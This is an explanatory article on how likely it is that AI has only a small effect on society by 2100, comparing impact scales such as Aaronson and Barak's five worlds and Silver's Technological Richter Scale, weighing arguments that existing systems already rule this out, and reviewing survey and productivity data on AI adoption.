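# The chance that AI has little effect on society by 2100, and the argument that this is already ruled out

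## The question and the scales on which impact is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of techniques that let computers do tasks that take intelligence in a person, such as translating a letter, writing a program or spotting a tumour on a scan. Forecasters disagree about how it will affect society over the rest of this century. Some expect it to end the human species, and some expect a second industrial revolution. Others expect that people in 2100 will use AI every day but the world will look much as it would have without it. Some forecasters give this last outcome a real probability, while their opponents say that the systems already in use have ruled it out.

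Much of this disagreement comes from the word "little". Credit cards changed how people pay, the internet changed most of what offices do, and farming changed human life as a whole. Someone who says AI will have little effect may mean that it will have less effect than the internet, or only less than farming, and these are very different predictions.

### Five worlds and a fizzle

The term "AI-Fizzle" comes from *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), a blog post in which the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five extreme futures. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon and AI disappoints the people who expected most of it. In Futurama, AI sets off a revolution as large as the scientific or industrial one, remains a tool in human hands, and does far more good than harm. In AI-Dystopia, the technology is much the same, but governments and companies use it for surveillance,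 large numbers of jobs disappear, and a tiny elite takes the gains. In Singularia, AI no longer needs human data or hardware to improve, outgrows humanity as a new species might, and treats people kindly. In Paperclipalypse, AI is just as powerful but is hostile or indifferent to people and wipes them out. The name alludes to a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

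Aaronson and Barak modeled their five worlds on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds that correspond to five possible answers to open problems in the theory of computation. Exactly one of Impagliazzo's worlds is the real one, and it always has been. Aaronson and Barak, however, allow for mixtures of their worlds, for futures that fit none of the five, and for moves from one world to another, because AI's effect depends on law and society as well as on mathematics. They assigned no probabilities to their worlds, and the ones people now cite come from later polls and markets.

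Their account of AI-Fizzle is milder than the name suggests. AI in that world "still has a significant impact" because it replaces some workers, helps others and raises productivity. It falls short only of current expectations, and they liken it to nuclear power rather than to the industrial or computer revolution. They also distinguish it from a "cryptocurrency fizzle". The cause might be politics, or it might be cost, if the data and computing that AI needs rise so steeply with each gain in performance and reliability that humans remain cheaper and more dependable for most jobs. An AI worth far more than it costs to build and run would then always remain a couple of decades off, as fusion power has. AI would not define the twenty-first century, and both its benefits and its harms would be limited.

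Readers of the post objected to how it sorted possible futures. The physicist John Preskill asked which category covered a world in which people become cyborgs. Aaronson answered that it would belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards such a life as heaven, hell or neither. Another reader, Malcolm S, said the list lacked a future in which civilisation changes quickly and thoroughly, but with such mixed results that its overall value is a matter of opinion. Isaac Grosof questioned the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse because it depends on what happens to humans, not on whether their successors live well. These objections all concern whether a large change is good, not where the boundary lies between AI-Fizzle and the other scenarios.

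A different weakness does affect that boundary. The five worlds describe outcomes but not their causes. A ban, a shortage of data or public indifference would all lead to AI-Fizzle, so someone who knew that AI-Fizzle was coming would still not know why. Two histories that differ by a single government decision might also end in different worlds.

Later writers also changed the threshold. The definition of AI-Fizzle on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is widely discussed, requires that nobody ever creates transformative AI (roughly, AI that matters as much as the industrial revolution did) and that AI's overall effect on civilisation stays smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution. The word "ever" is new, and it means that creating transformative AI in 2300 would rule out a fizzle, whatever happened in the twenty-first century.

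Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a market where people bet play money, labels the AI-Fizzle option "AI tech doesn't have a huge impact". The original description appears underneath, but the label doesn't mention computers or industry, so a trader who reads only the label has to decide what counts as huge. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses "AI-fizzle" for a world in which AI proves "only internet big". This usage fits poorly with the original description, which counts a revolution on the scale of the information revolution as Futurama.

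### The Technological Richter Scale

Mowshowitz's post is mainly about a finer scale, the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which Nate Silver, the American statistician and election forecaster, proposed in his book *On the Edge* (2024). The TRS ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. A 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, a 4 is an invention somebody pays for, and a 5 matters within its own category, as a leading brand of windshield wipers does. The levels relevant to AI start at 6.

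| Level | What an invention needs | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A place on the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | To be a leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | To be a candidate for technology of the century, with disruption throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
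| 9 | To rank among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | To begin a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another "technological singularity" |

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale. Each step up stands for ten times the effect, and inventions of each higher level come along about a tenth as often. If the effect grows as 10^L, where L is the level, then AI at 8.1 has only 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times the effect of AI at 7.9, even though one counts as level 8 and the other as level 7, while AI at 7.1 and AI at 7.9 are both level 7 but differ by a factor of about six. Finding the chance of a small effect requires the probability at each level, because an average can mislead. A forecaster who thinks 6 and 10 are equally likely, and everything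 else is impossible, has an average of 8 despite being certain that an 8 will not happen.

Where an invention belongs on the scale is a matter of judgement. Silver puts credit cards low in the 7s, below social media. Zvi thinks this is too low, at least if debit cards count too, and that an 8 is plausible. Silver also puts the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which Zvi thinks makes no sense. In a poll Zvi ran, the blockchain lost so heavily to various 6s that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwaves then lost just as clearly to real 7s. He also cites an estimate from the chatbot Claude that microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time, compared with a market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrency.

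A blogger's polls and a chatbot's estimate don't settle much, and hours saved in the kitchen are a different kind of quantity from the price of an asset. Still, the disagreement is about a whole level, a factor of ten, over inventions that anyone can already inspect, so judgements about AI in 2100 can hardly be firmer.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses Silver's scale in a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments. Panellists give a probability for each level from 5 to 10 that AI might reach by the end of 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The survey's examples differ slightly from Silver's. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), lists the Industrial Revolution beside the printing press at level 9, as a "technology of the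 millennium". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the rise of humans as the example for level 10.

Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* likewise treats the emergence of our species as the only earlier 10. It would rate AI a 10 only if AI systems could do almost anything people can do, including exercising judgement and taste, robots came close to the same standard in physical work, and materials and manufacturing advanced a long way.

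Three readings of "little" follow from the scale. On the low threshold, AI has little effect if it stays below level 7, in the company of the VCR. On the middle threshold it stays below 8, so it may rival social media but not cars, electricity or the internet. On the high threshold it stays below 9, and AI could matter as much as electricity and still count as having had little effect, because it fell short of agriculture and the printing press. Whatever is little by the low threshold is little by the other two as well, so for any one forecaster

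P(L < 7) ≤ P(L < 8) ≤ P(L < 9).

A person who puts the chance of little effect at 5% and a person who puts it at 60% may therefore hold exactly the same beliefs about AI. (Whether AI has already crossed one of these lines is a dispute of its own.)

AI-Fizzle matches the middle threshold only roughly. Its upper limit is the impact of the computer revolution, but Silver's examples rate the internet an 8 and don't rate computing as a whole. AI that mattered as much as the car, but less than computing as a whole, would be an 8 and might still count as a fizzle. AI-Fizzle also has a lower limit, because Aaronson and Barak describe a world in which AI still has a significant impact. A world in which AI mattered no more than the VCR would fall below anything they describe. None of their five worlds corresponds to the low threshold.

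### Transformative AI and the growth test

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares this definition with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe had written of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but gave no measure of "radical". Zhang and Dafoe later wrote of long-term impacts that may be as profound as the industrial revolution. Horowitz meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which describes what a system can do but leaves open its effect on society.

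Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world economic output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years to find out what a comparison with the industrial revolution would require. Both curves rise sharply at the industrial revolution, and no other single technological change has affected them as broadly. Electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed many parts of life, but neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as farming did. Silver also ranks electricity one level below agriculture.

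Their own scheme has three levels. AI is narrowly transformative if it permanently changes one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is transformative if its effects run through most of life and society, as electricity's do, and radically transformative if they match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Change at every level has to be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. But a change can be permanent without being large. One of their examples of a technology too entrenched to dislodge is the QWERTY keyboard, which has held its place for nearly 140 years.

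These schemes can disagree sharply. Silver rates nuclear weapons a 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, though he admits they are an odd case. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them to illustrate the narrowest kind of transformation. AI as important as electricity would be transformative in their sense but not in Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's sense is more useful here because it sits at about level 9, which makes "no transformative AI" nearly the same as the high threshold. It also exposes a fault in the LessWrong definition, which combines a condition at the high threshold, the absence of transformative AI, with one near the middle threshold, an effect smaller than the computer revolution's. For this century, only the second, stricter condition matters, and AI as big as electricity would meet the first but probably fail the second.

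Some writers use more measurable tests instead. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, mentions tests by which AI would have to account for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, or drive major scientific discoveries independently. Economic growth is a simpler test. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky discusses the chance of "explosive growth" by 2100, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. It has grown by a few per cent a year for the last two centuries. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half. Karnofsky thought that AI able to automate all the human work behind scientific and technological progress might push growth to 100% a year or more.

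If AI caused growth of 30% a year, its effect would be too large to count as little on any threshold. The absence of such growth would be much weaker evidence that the effect was little. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 5% a year from 2030 until 2100, the world would end the century nearly four times as rich as it would otherwise have been, even though growth never came close to 30%.

### Harms, benefits and dates

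LEAP's question concerns AI's "net impact on human society", which could be read as its benefits minus its harms. If an effect at level 7 counts as one unit, an effect at level 8 counts as ten. Suppose AI brings ten units of benefit and nine of harm. The net effect is then one unit, which puts AI at level 7 with credit cards, while the gross effect, the sum of the two, is nineteen units, or about 8.3 on the scale. In that world AI might have cured several major diseases and put a third of people out of work, and people would not say that it had changed little.

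Silver's scale makes sense only if it measures gross effects, without subtracting harms from benefits. Level 10 includes AI taking control away from humans, which would be an enormous negative number on a net scale, and Silver's scale has no place for negative numbers. Silver uses a separate chart to show how well things might turn out at each level, and by Zvi's account it divides level 10 evenly between very good and very bad outcomes. Aaronson and Barak make a related point that some people might describe a future as Futurama and others might describe the same future as AI-Dystopia. Both groups would agree that AI had changed a great deal. AI will have had little effect only if its benefits and its harms are both small.

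The questions' end dates are a similar problem, since none of them is 2100. The LEAP question stops at the end of 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves on 1 January 2050. The Manifold market resolves in 2150 according to the opinion of the site's moderators, because its creator thought 2050 might be too early for a correct answer. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, which has the same five labels, also runs to 2150 and pays out on the closest option if none applies. AI could look like a fizzle in 2050 and still transform society by 2100.

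The phrase "by 2100" can refer to the highest level that AI reaches at any time before then, or to the difference that AI makes to the world in that year. Suppose that AI runs most of the economy in the 2060s, and that a war then destroys so many chip factories and data centres that people in 2100 live much as people did in 1990. AI would have reached level 9 but left few traces in 2100. One trader on Manifold asked whether a similar case, in which a third world war ended the attempt to build superintelligence, would count as AI-Fizzle. The market's rules don't cover this. The two readings agree when change is practically irreversible, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, because whatever AI had done by the 2060s would still be there in 2100. When change can be undone, the more natural reading is probably that a level once reached still counts.

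In one possible version of 2100, AI has not improved since the 2030s. Software does most translation, bookkeeping, customer service and routine programming. Schoolchildren have an AI tutor on their phones, and doctors consult a program before they prescribe. Some occupations have shrunk and others have grown, but most adults still work, and the world economy has grown at about its old rate. A historian judges that AI mattered somewhat more than social media and somewhat less than the internet, and rates its impact at 7.8.

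On the low threshold, AI's effect was not little, because 7.8 is far above the VCR's score. On the high threshold, it was clearly little. This world also has no transformative AI and growth far below 30%, and it fits AI-Fizzle fairly well. On the middle threshold, the effect was little by only 0.2 of a level, which is much smaller than the disagreement over credit cards. A second historian who agreed on all the facts but thought more highly of the tutors, and gave AI an 8.1, would reverse the middle answer.

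## The argument that the question is already settled

The historian who gave AI a 7.8 could look back over the whole century. Some people think that nobody needs to wait so long, because the AI systems that already exist have decided the matter. They rarely write the argument out in full, but it comes to three premises:

1. AI has little impact only if its effect falls below some stated threshold.
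2. Existing AI systems have already crossed that threshold, or will cross it as they spread, even if nobody ever builds better ones.
3. Nothing that happens before 2100 will undo this.

If all of this is true, the probability that AI has little impact by 2100 is close to zero.

The "or" in the premise about existing systems joins two claims that need very different evidence. In the strong form of the argument, AI has already crossed the threshold, which anyone can check, at least roughly, against how people live and work now. In the weak form, the crossing is only locked in. AI's locked-in effect is the effect existing systems would have once firms, schools and governments had finished working out what to do with them, if nobody ever built better ones.

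The difference also matters for the claim that nothing will undo the effect. If "by 2100" refers to the highest level AI ever reaches, a threshold that AI crossed by 2026 stays crossed, so the strong argument doesn't depend on whether there are future wars or bans. The weak argument does, because a war in 2030 could stop existing systems from spreading far enough.

### The 8.0 that is "baked in"

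Silver's chart shows how good or bad each level of impact might be, and a line on it marks what AI had already done. Zvi, who reproduces the chart, gives the line's label as "AI has already passed this threshold" and thinks the line should be higher, but he immediately concedes that AI had not yet mattered as much as the technologies at level 7. This implies that Silver drew the line below level 7, so it doesn't support the strong argument, even on the low threshold.

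Zvi's own claim is weak in this sense, though he states it boldly. Writing in 2024, he imagined that AI never got better than about the level of GPT-5, one generation beyond the models then available, and that these models did nothing dramatically better than their predecessors. Even then, he thought, "an 8.0 is already baked in", and the improvements he felt very confident about would bring AI to about 8.5. He expected costs to fall by at least another factor of ten, engineers to build better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and people to learn to write better prompts and fit the models into ordinary life. He called it inevitable that AI would catch up with the level-7 technologies "if civilization continues relatively normally".

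He meant this as a minimum that would hold even if the sceptics were right about progress. He lists many arguments against transformative AI, and one of the few he takes seriously is that AI is near the top of an S-curve, where each further gain isn't worth the resources it takes. The 8.0 is what he expected people to get out of AI in that case.

Zvi also asked his Twitter followers how advanced the leading models would have to become before AI was at least as big as the internet, a solid 8. Only 45% agreed with him that GPT-5-level models would be enough. People who follow an AI blogger are probably more impressed by AI than the public is, so 45% is low support for a claim he considered safe. But the poll is only weak evidence against him, since the other 55% may have thought that slightly better models would be enough, and may have expected them within a few years. OpenAI has since released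 GPT-5, so models at that level now exist, but people still disagree about their consequences.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, makes a similar claim about jobs. In a March 2026 post on X, he said that even if AI development stopped immediately, a substantial part of white-collar work would still change, "often unrecognizably", over the next five to ten years. *The AI Plateau* (2026), a machine-written article on gentic.news, quotes the post.

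Mollick (2024) wrote in *The Present Future* that GPT-4-class systems already had more capabilities than people had absorbed, so years of change lay ahead even if development stopped that day. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, reports that he predicted ten more years of disruption just from making existing language models work better with tools and particular industries, although he considered a halt in progress the least likely of his four scenarios. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that "the change is baked in", but also that AI was probably not yet responsible for any large-scale change in the labour market.

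Zvi in 2024 and Mollick at the end of 2025 both claimed that AI had done fairly little so far and that existing systems guaranteed a great deal more. Their confidence comes from what Mollick calls a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* gives an example. Users of Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software, found a way to make it produce finished programs without human help. One of the people behind the method was a goatherd in Australia. If amateurs can still find large new uses for a product after its release, its makers probably haven't found them all.

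### A fizzle can include a large effect

AI-Fizzle, as Aaronson and Barak describe it, includes a significant impact. The things AI already does, such as writing code and tutoring students, therefore don't rule it out, though people often argue that they do. These uses rule out only the "cryptocurrency fizzle", in which AI has little effect.

Even an effect as large as the 8.0 Zvi predicts would not settle the question under every definition. On the middle threshold, an 8.0 is just enough to rule out little impact. But Zvi's "AI-fizzle" is an AI only as big as the internet, so a guaranteed 8.0 would rule out only outcomes smaller than a fizzle.

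Mollick doesn't name a threshold. If he is right about white-collar work, AI will easily reach level 7, but level 8 requires disruption throughout society. Spreadsheets and email changed office work so much that a clerk from 1970 would hardly have recognised it, yet few people would say either affected society as much as electricity did. Whether Mollick's forecast amounts to an 8 depends on how far the changes extend beyond the office, which he doesn't discuss in his post.

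Forecasters asked about AI-Fizzle by name have not treated it as impossible. In a July 2025 copy of the Metaculus question, 230 forecasters together gave it 11.8%, and traders on Manifold put it at 10%. They could be wrong, but they already knew about ChatGPT, so anyone who says the outcome is ruled out has to explain what else they missed.

Some people may have left AI-Fizzle out without arguing against it. In the comments under *Five Worlds of AI*, a reader called matt described two camps in the debate about AI safety. One worries about whether the future will be Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other about whether it will be Singularia or Paperclipalypse. He said neither camp expects a fizzle. This is a reasonable way to divide up safety work, because a fizzle leaves less to worry about, but it isn't evidence of how likely a fizzle is.

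### Use, money and attention

A different problem with the strong argument is that the most impressive numbers about AI don't measure its effect. Mollick counts a billion weekly users of generative AI, but someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe that week counts the same as a programmer who has handed over most of her job.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to a widely read forecast that superhuman AI would outdo the industrial revolution within a decade. He wrote that AI's impact so far had been "far less than either cell phones or the internet". He would hate to lose his phone or the web but could happily live without generative AI, and he guessed that many other people would also give up AI first. He added that AI's effects on employment and measured productivity had been modest.

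Zvi thinks mobile phones are reasonably a 7 and plausibly an 8. If AI had done far less than phones by 2025, it was certainly below the middle threshold and may have been below the low one. Zvi concedes nearly as much, so the two of them disagree less about the past than their tone suggests.

Marcus's test rests on his guess about what people would give up, not on a survey. More importantly, people miss a technology once they have arranged their lives around it, which takes time. Most people in 1995 could have given up the web without much trouble, yet it later reached an 8. His test is therefore decent evidence that generative AI hasn't yet crossed the middle threshold, but poor evidence about whether existing systems eventually will.

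His comparison also depends on what counts as AI. Marcus says he loves web search and that AI powers it. If AI includes the software that ranks search results and chooses what people see on social media, it deserves some credit for technologies that Silver rates at 7 or 8, and the strong argument looks better, at least on the low threshold. Zvi and Marcus scored generative AI alone, while the forecasting questions about the five worlds use only the term "AI".

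Marcus also isn't predicting that AI will have little effect. He doubts that AI as capable as a person will arrive within three years, but says he can't promise it won't arrive within ten. Someone who accepts everything he says about the present could still think that AI is very unlikely to have only a small impact by 2100.

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is much more hostile. In a 2025 guide to arguing with people he calls AI boosters, he denies that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time proved it was useful, because it has always had a free version and the press has advertised it constantly (he cites a count of more than 10,900 headlines in its first few months). He also denies that investment proves usefulness. The big technology companies had spent over $500 billion on equipment and buildings in eighteen months, which shows what their managers expected,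 but in his view the companies still had no product with a clear use for a mass market.

He is right that users, spending and headlines are not effects, but they are still some evidence of effects. People who come back to AI every week presumably get something out of it, and a technology that nobody used could hardly have changed much. However, this evidence can't place AI at a particular level on the scale, because a toy can have as many users as a tool.

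Zitron also rejects the usual reply that these are early days. He says a lack of public awareness and infrastructure held back the early internet, while generative AI has had money, computing power and publicity from the start. He adds that the early internet's uses were obvious, since nobody had to explain why someone might buy a book online. He argues that if generative AI were going to matter, its real uses would be visible by now.

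This is a serious objection to the weak argument, but his own figures count against it. He reports that 52% of American adults used the internet in 2000, near the height of the dot-com boom, and that it took another nineteen years to reach 90%. Money and fame can get a product to people quickly, but they do much less to speed up redesigning a job or changing a law.

Part of his case is also out of date. He wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative, don't work at all. In June 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that the first real coding agents had appeared in late 2025, and cited a study suggesting that they had led to seventeen times as much code. More code doesn't affect society until the programs do something for somebody, but it is now hard to maintain that agents don't work.

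Zitron has a useful rule that anyone who begins a sentence with "AI will" should either say what AI can do today or name a date. In a March 2026 post, Mollick gave 2036 as the latest date by which the change in white-collar work should have arrived.

### A locked-in effect is still a forecast

Even that date won't allow a clean test, because Mollick's claim is about what would happen if development stopped, and it has not stopped. The same is true of his 2024 claim about GPT-4-class systems. Companies have moved on to better models, so nobody will ever know how much GPT-4 would have changed offices by 2034 if no better model had followed. The rise of coding agents confirms that AI matters more than it did in 2024, but it is little evidence of what the 2024 systems would have achieved by themselves.

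The phrase "locked in" is misleading, because the effect hasn't happened yet and depends on millions of later decisions by people who may find the technology too costly, too unreliable or too much trouble. Aaronson and Barak's comparison with nuclear power applies here. People were once thrilled by nuclear power's seemingly limitless potential, most of which is still unrealised. An observer in the 1950s could have said that its effect on the world's energy was locked in, even if nobody ever designed a better reactor.

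The comparison with nuclear power isn't perfect, because a government can refuse to license a reactor, while no single office decides what the billion people who already have a chatbot do with it. But widespread chatbot use is a much smaller change than the transformation of hospitals or courts, where regulators have as much say over AI as they had over reactors.

Cost is another of the later conditions. Zvi assumes that it will fall at least tenfold, while Zitron says that it has been going up. Zitron cites an estimate by Ewa Szyszka, writing for the software company Kilocode, that the cost of running models inside applications grew about tenfold in two years. The price per token (a short piece of text, the unit companies charge by) had stayed the same for the best models, but newer "reasoning" models used far more tokens on each task. Zvi has the stronger case on this point, because his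 claim is about what existing systems will do if nobody builds better ones. Those systems would then be older models, which Zitron allows may have become cheaper.

How fast AI spreads may depend on whether it keeps improving. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a reason to expect it to spread quickly through firms, institutions and habits. Companies were slow to adopt computers because they needed IT departments, security experts and special software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a skilled person, could provide all of this and also train their employees. Regulation is the strongest reason to expect slower adoption, although the blog notes that it had delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

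Even if this argument holds for AGI, it doesn't show that the effect of today's systems is locked in. If progress stopped now, there would be no AGI to install itself in every company, and AI would have to spread the way computers did, with human consultants and several rounds of failed projects. Assuming that progress stops makes the weak argument sound cautious, but it also removes one of the best reasons to expect rapid change.

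It is also unclear how much of the work existing systems can do. In a round table in Astrid's *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that current and near-future models will be unable to do many things, and that it is very unrealistic to expect agents to do much of the work while people supervise. Another speaker points out that removing the driver from a mining truck saves only a very small part of the cost of mining. But the same speaker expects tiny bits of automation to accumulate, so that people looking back after ten to twenty years will find that everything is different.

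If AI's effects accumulate slowly, nobody will be able to say on which day AI crossed the threshold, and sceptics who look for a dramatic change each year won't find one. But slow accumulation can also level off at 7.6. The evidence for a capability overhang makes it very likely that existing systems will do more than they have so far. It doesn't show how much more, and going from the lower 7s to an 8 means multiplying the effect several times over.

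### Whether anything could undo it

Mollick accepts that a financial crash, a technical obstacle or government restrictions might slow AI down, but he writes that it is "too useful and too ubiquitous to disappear". The passage is from his book *Co-Existence* and appears in Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*.

He is very probably right that a crash wouldn't remove it. Some people compare spending on AI to spending in the 1990s on fibre-optic cable, which remained useful after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. Zitron thinks this is a bad comparison because cable is versatile, while AI chips lose value and suit few other purposes. But he also says an A100, an older AI chip, sells on eBay for about $3,000. A trained model is a file that people can copy at almost no cost, and cheap secondhand chips would make it easier to run.

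However, a technology can be too useful to abandon and still stay at level 7 permanently. Credit cards and nuclear power, for example, have both lasted without rising above that level.

War is a harder case. One trader on Manifold thought AI-Fizzle was underrated because a country that saw itself losing the race to superintelligence might start a nuclear conflict before the winner got there. Zvi's proviso that civilisation should continue "relatively normally" assumes that this doesn't happen. That is a fair assumption when describing what AI can do, but a probability for 2100 has to include the chance of such a war.

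### The argument in numbers

Suppose that a threshold counts as crossed if AI has reached it at any time before 2100. Then

P(little by 2100) = P(not yet crossed) × P(never crossed later, given not yet crossed).

The strong argument is meant to show that the first factor is small, and the weak argument that the second is. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the two factors combine.

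| Threshold | Not yet crossed | Never crossed later, given not yet crossed | Little by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 7) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015, or 1.5% |
| Middle (below 8) | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2375, or about 24% |

The argument nearly succeeds on the low threshold. Someone might reasonably think that AI has, more likely than not, already become one of the leading inventions of the decade. If it hasn't, existing systems are close to that level, and more than seventy years remain for them to reach it.

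A sceptic could object that 0.05 is too low. If AI had failed to reach level 7 despite a billion users and several years of trying, that would suggest the technology is less useful than it looks, and a person who learned of it should become more doubtful about the future too. Raising the second factor to 0.20 gives 6%, which is four times as much but still small.

On the middle threshold, the first factor barely lowers the answer, because almost nobody in this dispute claims that AI already matters as much as electricity or the internet. Even someone who gave that claim a 50% chance would only bring the answer down to 12.5%. The answer depends mostly on the second factor, and one way to get 0.25 for it is to ask whether AI will keep improving. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI never gets much better than it is now, and that existing systems would then have a 60% chance of stopping short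 of level 8, which contributes 0.18. In the other 70% of cases, much better systems arrive, and we might give them a 10% chance of also stopping short, because people restrict them or a war intervenes, which contributes 0.07.

Someone who fully accepts Zvi's claim about the 8.0 would have to change both parts of the estimate. Existing systems would be enough if left alone, and better ones could hardly do less, so only an interruption could keep AI's effect small. If that person gave an interruption a 3% chance, the estimate for the middle threshold would fall from 24% to just under 3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from a single forecast about how far existing systems will spread and how much they will change society. In Zvi's poll, 55% of people did not agree with him on that forecast.

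The argument from existing systems fails at the high threshold. Zvi estimated that these systems, with all the improvements he was very confident about, could reach level 8.5, and an effect at level 9 is about three times as large as one at 8.5. Only much better AI could close that gap, and anyone who expects it is no longer arguing that the question is already settled.

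## Measured effects on jobs, firms and output

The estimates of what existing AI has settled used invented numbers for the chance that AI hasn't yet crossed each threshold, and measurements can replace some of that guesswork. For AI to change society through work, people have to use it, it has to make them faster, their employers have to produce more or spend less as a result, and this has to happen at enough companies to change employment and national output. Economists now have data on each step, mostly from the United States. The effects they find are largest in the first steps and become smaller, or harder to attribute to AI, in the later ones.

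### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and at the end of July 2026, 22% said they used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that this was four percentage points more than at the start of the year. The share that expected to use AI within six months was another three points higher.

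Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable because the question has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job adverts should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of the apparent growth between 2024 and 2026 therefore comes from the rewording, but the rise during 2026 isn't affected by it.

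Other surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve compared three estimates for late 2025, according to TechInformed. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, a survey of individuals found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The Federal Reserve says the figures differ partly because the surveys define use differently, some respondents know more than others, and some are perhaps keener to look modern.

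Firm size alone could account for much of the difference between 18% and 78%. For example, if one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm has adopted AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it. Neither percentage measures how many of those employees use AI themselves.

Many firms that have adopted AI don't seem to do much with it. In a February 2026 Census survey that Tran describes, about half of the businesses that used AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task, and most of the rest said it supplemented their employees' work. The Census Bureau's definition of AI also includes machine learning and voice recognition, which businesses have used for a decade or more, so not all of the 22% use chatbots or agents.

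The New York Fed found much wider adoption among businesses in its region in August 2026. More than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers used AI, compared with 40% and 26% a year earlier. But these firms' investments were generally modest, and a small share of their workers accounted for most of the use, according to the bank's summary, quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*.

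Nationally, most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to what they do (Garcia Luna 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*). Among non-adopters in the New York survey, more than a third worried about privacy or security, about as many worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills. They cited cost least often. Better products could remove the worry about accuracy, but lower prices alone probably wouldn't persuade many of these firms.

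The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that people have adopted generative AI about as quickly as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s. That is fast, and personal computers turned out to matter a great deal. But the comparison only covers use, and the bank calls the effects on productivity uncertain.

### From faster coding to finished software

The best evidence on speed comes from programming, partly because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Studies often count pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before they are added to the main program.

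He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

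AI may not have caused all of this increase. Developers who started early were already much more productive than their coworkers, and the whole company was under pressure to meet a target. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone by using developers whose AI use hadn't changed that month as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers gained a little as soon as they started using the tools and much more as they kept using them.

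Even that figure is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the passage of time. They also acknowledge that the link between long use and high output could partly reflect reverse causation, since a developer who produces more code will accumulate more AI-written code.

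Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by, for example, splitting one pull request into three. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that these findings don't show whether the additional code was worth having.

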